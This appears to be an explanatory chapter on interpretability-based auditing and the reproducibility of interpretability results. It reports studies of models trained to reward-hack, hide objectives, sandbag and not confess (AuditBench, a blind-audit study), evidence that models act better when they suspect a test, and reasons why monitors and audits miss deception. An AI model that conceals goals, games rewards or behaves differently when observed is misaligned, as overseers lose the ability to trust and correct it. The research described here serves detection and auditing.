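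A second check helps most if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a reviewer confirms 90% of the harmful conversations that the probe flagged and 1% of the harmless ones. About 86 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so 46% of the confirmed alarms would be correct. But the harmless conversations that a probe flags aren't typical. Many may be legitimate security questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14% of such questions. If the reviewer confirmed 14% of the false alarms instead, about 1,400 would remain, and fewer than 6% of the confirmed alarms would be correct.

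### Audits of models with planted behaviour

An auditor often doesn't know which behaviour to look for and has to find one before explaining it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether this is possible in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to seek high scores in unintended ways, known as reward hacking, and to conceal this objective. Four teams investigated the model without knowing the objective, and three found it.

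Three successes out of four show that a blind audit can work, but four attempts are too few to establish how much the internal tools contributed. In another 2025 audit, by Taylor and colleagues, some models deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities, and auditors could not identify these models from their inputs and outputs alone.

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so later studies use AI agents as auditors. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's interests. They trained four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, and trained every one not to confess.

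The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model in every condition and had one extra tool in most of them. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The experimenters ran 16 audits for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best tools had another model write many varied prompts, ran the target on all of them and returned the results, without using activations. The auditor succeeded in 58.0% of audits when the target continued plain text outside the chat format, 53.2% when it wrote the user's next message, and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its answer.

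The five internal tools included SAEs, an activation verbaliser and steering. How much they helped depended on how the experimenters had trained the target.

| How the target learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Average change from adding an internal tool |
|---|---|---|
| Documents describing it | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | about zero |
| Documents describing it | Stronger | −3.5 points |
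| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

A tool can lower the success rate by misleading the auditor. Steering the target towards honesty reduced success to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported faults they didn't have.

An SAE clearly helped in one case, where the target had learned to be sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The auditor discovered this in only 1 of 16 audits with chat alone. With the SAE, it saw features related to regulation and AI governance, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8 of 16. However, two of the tools that generate prompts each succeeded in 15 of 16. None of the internal tools helped the auditor discover another behaviour, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, but having the target write user messages worked in 14 or 15 of 16 audits.

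The auditor sometimes failed to use internal evidence that was available. One target model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that gave the expected test results. The SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

AuditBench measures how well an auditor discovers a behaviour, which is only the first step in diagnosing it. In the regulation case, the auditor got a topic from the SAE features and confirmed the bias from the target's answers, without having to show that the features caused it. To show that, an auditor would have to change the features and check whether the target's answers about AI laws changed while its opinions on other topics stayed the same.

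Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training, because narrow training changes a small and readable part of a model's activations. Better auditors might also learn more from the same tools. For now, the results are a reason for auditors to start with varied prompts and use internal tools to find leads the prompts miss.

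### Representations of being tested

When developers release a model, many publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety tests. In its recent cards, Anthropic uses internal evidence to examine a weakness of these tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. In March 2025, Apollo Research reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often identified alignment evaluations as tests.

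A developer can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, but the model may suspect one without writing it down. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, internal evidence indicated that in about 29% of the audit transcripts, the model privately considered that it might be in a test.

That figure shows only that the suspicion was encoded. To find out whether suspicion affects behaviour, Anthropic weakened the representations of being tested in Claude Opus 4.6 and repeated its automated audits. According to the card, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Other evaluations changed little.

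Anthropic offered two interpretations. The model may behave better because it represents the conversation as a test, in which case the tests underestimate misuse in real conversations. Or representing a request as a possible test may be part of how the model recognises suspicious requests, and the same representation may appear when a real user makes one.

Suppose the model helps with 2% of harmful requests in normal tests and with 5% after the intervention (invented numbers). The rate with real users could be close to 5% under the first interpretation but should stay near 2% under the second. The intervention can't show which interpretation is right, because weakening the representation would increase misuse under both. Mowshowitz thinks the question should be fairly easy to test. One way would be to measure how often the representation is active during real attempts at misuse. If it is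 active as often there as in the tests, the second interpretation is more likely.

Mowshowitz reports that the steering made the model mention tests less often but had little effect on suspicions it did not express, depending on the conditions. Removing the suspicions completely might therefore have had a larger effect. The steering may also have damaged the model's general ability to recognise harmful requests, so the comparison needs edits of the same size in unrelated directions. It would also help to try the method on a model trained to behave differently in tests, such as the one Hua and colleagues steered in 2025 to act as if it were deployed.

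*White-Box Interpretability*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, describes interventions on the model's emotion representations. Anthropic derived these from the activations the model produced for stories about characters with particular feelings. Steering towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, and steering towards negative ones reduced them. These effects are evidence that the model uses the representations, although their direction is surprising.

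The same card relies partly on an activation verbaliser, whose output may include fabricated details. Anthropic treated a concept as well supported if it appeared consistently in the verbaliser's output at many positions in the text. Consistency helps rule out random errors, but neighbouring activations share most of their context, so a verbaliser that infers concepts from context can produce the same error for all of them.

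Such tests are still needed. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz reports an increase for that model too, although one set of test data suggested the opposite. He also quotes the card's overall rating of alignment risk as "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview".

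Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 24, 2026) reports no new concerning alignment properties. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are dated November 9, 2026 on its *Announcements* page. Goel writes in *Anthropic launches Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 with faster AI capabilities* that the company again considers high-stakes risks from misalignment low.

The experiments on being tested aren't enough on their own to support assurances such as these ratings. They help to show how far a model's behaviour in a test predicts its behaviour elsewhere, but they don't search the model for dangerous behaviour that none of the tests elicited.

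### How much assurance to expect

To see why an assurance needs coverage, suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a hidden mechanism for deception. Researchers examine 30% of its computations and would recognise 90% of such mechanisms there. If the mechanism could be anywhere with equal probability, they would miss it 73% of the time, since 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73. After they find nothing, the probability that it exists is:

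0.1 × 0.73 / (0.1 × 0.73 + 0.9) = 7.5%

The search has lowered the risk only from 10% to 7.5%. Examining every computation with the same skill would lower it to 1.1%.

Behavioural tests can also miss deception. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers it, a test of 10,000 random prompts has a 37% chance of missing it. If the trigger never occurs in the kinds of prompt the testers use, adding more prompts of those kinds won't reveal it.

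In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a target of 2027 for interpretability that can reliably detect most problems in a model. His strongest reason is that developers who don't understand a model's internal mechanisms can't predict behaviour such as deception, so they struggle to rule it out. This is a good reason to want such a tool, but it isn't evidence that the tool will exist by 2027.

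Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. The tools leave part of a model unexplained, and researchers can't tell how important that part is. He doesn't expect behavioural tests to be highly reliable either, so he still wants interpretability as one safeguard among several. His team's finding that SAEs miss useful information about harmful requests fits this view.

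Barez and colleagues also want several layers of defence, and their strongest argument is about false confidence. They point out that even careful explanations of small networks have needed revision. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues explained how small networks learn a type of mathematical operation. Stander and colleagues argued in 2024 that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and in 2025 Wu and colleagues found both incomplete. If experts can miss part of the mechanism in a network that small, finding no deception in a large language model is weak evidence that there is none.

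Even so, they expect internal analysis to remain indispensable in the near term, because it can diagnose failures that behavioural tests miss. They are less sure about the long term, when better training might prevent many of those failures.

In the example, the internal search misses the mechanism 73% of the time and the behavioural test misses it 37% of the time. If these misses are independent, both methods miss it 27% of the time, and combining them reduces the remaining risk to about 3%. But both methods could miss a mechanism for the same reason if it is active only on rare inputs, because researchers usually choose which components to examine by running the model on ordinary inputs.

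The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much coverage researchers can achieve and whether they can measure it. On current evidence, Nanda, and Barez and colleagues, have the stronger case. Internal tools added little in AuditBench even when a behaviour had been planted, and no method described so far can measure what share of a large model's relevant computations it has examined. Barez and colleagues want reports to state their coverage anyway, at least by naming what the analysis included. Researchers would report, for example, that they found no deception circuit among the tenth of components and connections with the highest attribution scores, rather than claim that the model has none.

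## Repeating the analysis and judging a published claim

An auditor who relies on a finding about a model's internals needs to know whether it would hold up in a second analysis. Researchers change one part of the analysis at a time to learn whether the finding is about the model itself, because rerunning the original code on the original data catches only mistakes in the code or the write-up.

| What changes | What a failure suggests |
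|---|---|
| Data sample | The sample was too small, or a few unusual examples decided the result |
| Random seed of the analysis | The method doesn't settle on one answer |
| Random seed of the model's training | Models of this design can learn more than one solution |
| Prompt wording | The result depends on the format, or on how badly the model did with the first wording |
| Layer | The finding holds at one site only, or the best layer won by luck |
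| Model | The claim covers fewer models than it seems to |
| Analysis settings | The researchers' choices produced part of the result |

A result that disappears in another model may still be true of the first one, but a result that disappears with a new random seed for the probe was never reliable. One example is the INLP result for part-of-speech tags, which reversed when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated the experiment.

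Prompt wording can change the size of an effect more than any other detail. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, compares results from Li and colleagues, who amplified a sentiment circuit in Gemma-2-2B and tested four wordings of one task, judging the sentiment of short texts. The scores are F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms.

| Prompt | Without the edit | With the edit | Gain |
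|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| 2 | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

The edited model scores between 82 and 90 whatever the wording, so the gain from the edit mostly reflects how poor the original prompt was. Switching from the first prompt to the fourth, without any edit, raises the score by 41 points. A paper that tried only the first prompt would have reported a very large gain from the edit.

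### The 2026 reproducibility track

BlackboxNLP opened a special track on reproducibility and reliability for its 2026 workshop. The organisers worried that popular methods can yield plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, and that some well-known findings about BERT and GPT-2 may hold only for particular datasets or models. They also admitted that papers repeating earlier work are hard to publish. They invited papers of up to six pages that reproduce an established result and add random baselines, effect sizes, and tests on other datasets and model configurations.

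A challenge run alongside the track suggests that participants do this by strengthening the baselines, removing parts of a method to see which ones matter, trying other models and tasks, or measuring the outcome differently, for instance by asking whether people find the method useful. BlackboxNLP explicitly welcomes negative results.

The rhyme-planning experiment was an obvious candidate for replication because Lindsey and colleagues ran it on a model that outsiders can't inspect. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, retested it for the track on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In Claude, changing the features for the rhyming word had worked only at the line break before the line. Jacopin tried every position in prompts that stopped just before the rhyme. In all seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme, the change worked at only one position, which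 was the last or second-to-last token, not the line break. The injected word became likely enough to change the text in only two of the seven, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85.

A prompt that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also let the models write the whole line. On Gemma 2 2B, adding a feature for "around" at the line break made "around" the first word of 703 of 720 lines. The number of lines that ended in the matching rhyme rose from 21 to 38 (p = 0.03), but this weak support for planning depended on lines that ended with "around" itself. Without those lines, the counts were 17 and 23 (p = 0.42).

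Jacopin reports an even stricter count that excludes every line containing the injected word. The number of rhymes then falls from 20 to 0. This drop means little, because only 17 of the steered lines did not open with "around", and at the normal rate fewer than one of those would be expected to have the rhyme.

All these tests depend on having found the right features, so Jacopin dropped the transcoder and copied Gemma's entire activation at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into another that differed only in the last word of its third line. The second poem's fourth line took on the first poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without the patch (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

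Jacopin calls the result a boundary condition, which seems right. Claude 3.5 Haiku is probably a hundred or more times larger than these models, and Hanna and Ameisen, whom Jacopin cites, found that planning grows stronger with size in Qwen3 models. The result doesn't weaken the evidence about Claude, but that evidence doesn't justify extending the claim to small models without testing them.

The retest also revealed a mistake in Jacopin's own earlier code. The code had read activations from the wrong place in the network, so rhyme features appeared active at the last token when their activity at the right place was exactly zero.

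### A neuron whose meaning changed with the dataset

The organisers' worry about BERT goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, which Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2021. Researchers often interpreted a neuron by collecting the sentences that activate it most strongly and looking for what they share. Bolukbasi and colleagues did this with several datasets. Within one dataset, a neuron's top sentences often shared a clear theme, but its top sentences from another dataset shared a different one. The same happened with directions that combine many neurons.

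Suppose a neuron responds to any sentence that combines a number with a contest. The sentences that activate it most would all be match results in sports reports and dates of battles in history books. Someone who read only the sports reports would label it "football scores" and find nothing to contradict the label. Bolukbasi and colleagues attributed such errors to the geometry of BERT's activations and to narrow datasets, each of which covers a small slice of English. They recommended testing an interpretation on more than one dataset.

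This error is easy to miss because repeating the analysis with a new random seed, or with a new sample from the same sports reports, would give the same wrong label.

### Where the variation in description scores comes from

Language models now write and score such labels for SAE features. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how much the scores depend on choices unrelated to the SAE. They used features from Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B and changed one of four things at a time: the text corpus, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the label, and the label's wording. They also compared three SAE designs.

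The four choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did, for every score and both models. Comparing four sources of variation with one favors the four, but a single source often accounted for more than the design did. For simulation scores on Pythia, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share was 11%, for detection scores on Apertus, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

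Reliability here means the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

Suppose three features score as follows (invented figures):

| Feature | First draw | Second draw |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The individual features' scores are unstable, even though the SAE's mean is 0.7 in both draws. Each feature also averages 0.7 across the two draws, so all the variance is within features and the ICC is 0. A researcher who picked the best-described feature would choose A after one draw and C after the other.

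The real ICCs are below, with Pythia first and Apertus second. Values under 0.5 count as poor, and estimates can be slightly negative. "Purity" measures whether strong activity is confined to the concept in the label.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
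| Model writing the label | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a feature's label hardly changes its scores, except for fuzzing. Drawing new examples from the same corpus changes them a great deal, though it shouldn't, since the feature and the corpus are the same. For three of the four scores, the ten highest-scoring features on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another about as often as chance would predict. The labels stay similar while their scores change, so comparing labels doesn't reveal the problem.

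A low ICC for the corpus is harder to interpret, because a feature for programming terms should score differently on Wikipedia and on computer code. But the rankings also differed between two corpora of general web text, so differences in subject matter can't be the whole explanation.

An ICC is also low when the features differ little in quality, even if the measurement is fairly precise. The table therefore gives more reason to distrust rankings of single features than averages over hundreds of them. Averaging over draws raises the ICC where it is above zero. By the standard formula, raising the ICC of Pythia's detection score from 0.18 to 0.75 would take about 14 draws.

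van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to run several draws and report the ICC, along with the corpus, the number of examples and the model that wrote the labels. Passing this check shows that a score is repeatable, though not that it measures interpretability. Their own study kept to one scoring model and one layer per network, with at most 267 features per condition.

### Circuits as estimates

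Circuits have a similar problem, because researchers choose a circuit's edges by their average effect on a sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats the circuit as a statistical estimate, which should come with a margin of error.

With exact patching in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. With attribution patching, the approximation that most circuit searches use, it was often larger than the mean. This alone needn't be serious, since averages over many prompts are much steadier than single values. But the search has to include or exclude each edge, and a tiny change in the averages can change which edges near the cutoff are included.

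To measure the effect on whole circuits, they used the bootstrap. It draws prompts at random from the original dataset until the new set is as large as the old one, so that some prompts occur twice and others not at all. They did this 100 times, repeated the whole search each time, and compared the circuits' edges:

overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in at least one

The overlap averaged 0.56 across three models and three tasks. It was 0.79 with new prompts from the same generator and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts, although the paraphrased prompts did not cover the agreement task. The bootstrapped circuits gave a different output from the full model on 44% of inputs.

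Analysis settings mattered even more. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on a task that requires a year later than the one in the prompt, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 edges and another produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 of their 35 distinct edges, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they differed from the full model on 19% and 20% of inputs, so a researcher who had found only one of them would have had no reason to suspect that the other existed.

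The overlap score can also make a disagreement look larger than it is. A third group of settings gave a circuit of 16 edges, whose overlap with the 28-edge circuit was 0.571. That equals 16 / 28, so the larger circuit contains all of the smaller one, and they differ only in where the search stopped. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that counting all edges equally may hide a stable core.

A stable circuit can still match the full model poorly. On subject-verb agreement in the same model, every group of settings had an overlap of at least 0.53 with the most typical circuit, but all these circuits disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of inputs.

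Méloux and colleagues want papers to report how much the circuits found overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples, and tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum overlap for calling a circuit stable. They also want researchers to vary the settings and the corrupted inputs. Their evidence comes from attribution patching and related methods, on models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Unstable estimates are compatible with the earlier finding that several circuits can fit the same behaviour, but don't prove it, because some of the instability might disappear with more data.

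### Testing against random networks

Méloux and others propose a further test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025). The title refers to a neuroscience experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict social emotions.

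The equivalent of the salmon is a network of the same architecture with random weights. Researchers apply their method to many such networks and count how often it scores as well as on the trained one:

p = (1 + random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + random networks tested)

If none of 99 random networks reaches the trained network's score, p is 1/100. Untrained-network controls for probes and SAEs use the same idea, but a single untrained network can't show how much the score varies by chance.

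Jacopin's retest passed a version of this check. Steering multiplied the injected word's probability by nearly ten million in the trained Gemma, and by at most 99 in copies with random or shuffled weights. Passing means only that the effect depends on what the network learned, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes the test as a low bar. A probe could pass it by finding information that the model never uses.

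### Picking the best of many layers

Most models have dozens of layers, and papers often highlight the one with the strongest result. Suppose researchers test 20 layers for a property that none of them encodes, and each test has a 5% chance of a false positive (an invented example). If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false finding is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

So if the tests were independent, the researchers would have a 64% chance of finding a layer that appears to encode the property. Neighbouring layers share most of their residual stream, so the true chance is usually lower, though still above 5%.

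Searching for the best layer also inflates the score. If a probe guesses at random between two labels, and each layer is tested on a separate set of 200 sentences, accuracy varies around 50% with a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The best of 20 layers will then score about 57% on average.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at each layer. Requiring p < 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 brings the chance of any false finding back to about 5%. Jacopin used a corrected threshold of 0.0042 for one group of tests, so a drop in Llama's rhymes with p = 0.048 did not count as significant, though it would have as a single test. Another remedy is to choose the layer on one set of sentences and report its score on a second set. Researchers can also repeat the whole search with shuffled labels and compare the best score from the real labels with the best score from the shuffled ones.

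*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) compares the effect of a candidate ablation on held-out examples with the effects of 1,000 random ablations. In a repeat on DistilGPT2, the candidate's effect still stood out from those of the random ablations (p = 0.001).

Layers are the most visible choice that researchers can search over, but they can also search over others, such as which feature to inject. In one of Jacopin's combinations, injecting a different feature for the same rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 to 33,860 times the word's starting probability. Even then, the word's probability was only 0.009, too low to change the text in practice. A paper that reported only the ratio for the better feature would have made a negligible effect look enormous.

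### Questions for a reader

- How many layers, features and prompts did the researchers try, and did they score the winner on new data? This catches results that won by luck.
- What does the method find in networks with random weights? This catches explanations that the method would produce for any network.
- How much does the result change when the researchers resample the data or draw new examples? This catches accidents of one sample.
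- Does the interpretation hold on text from a different source? This catches labels that describe the dataset.
- Do other reasonable settings and prompts give the same answer? This catches findings that the researchers' choices created.
- How large is the effect in absolute terms, and does it change what the model writes? This catches huge ratios over tiny baselines.
- Could something other than the claimed mechanism raise the score? This catches measures like the rhyme count that included the injected word.
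- Did anyone change the activation and get the predicted output? This catches information that is encoded but not used.
- Which models and inputs did the researchers test? This catches claims that reach further than their evidence.
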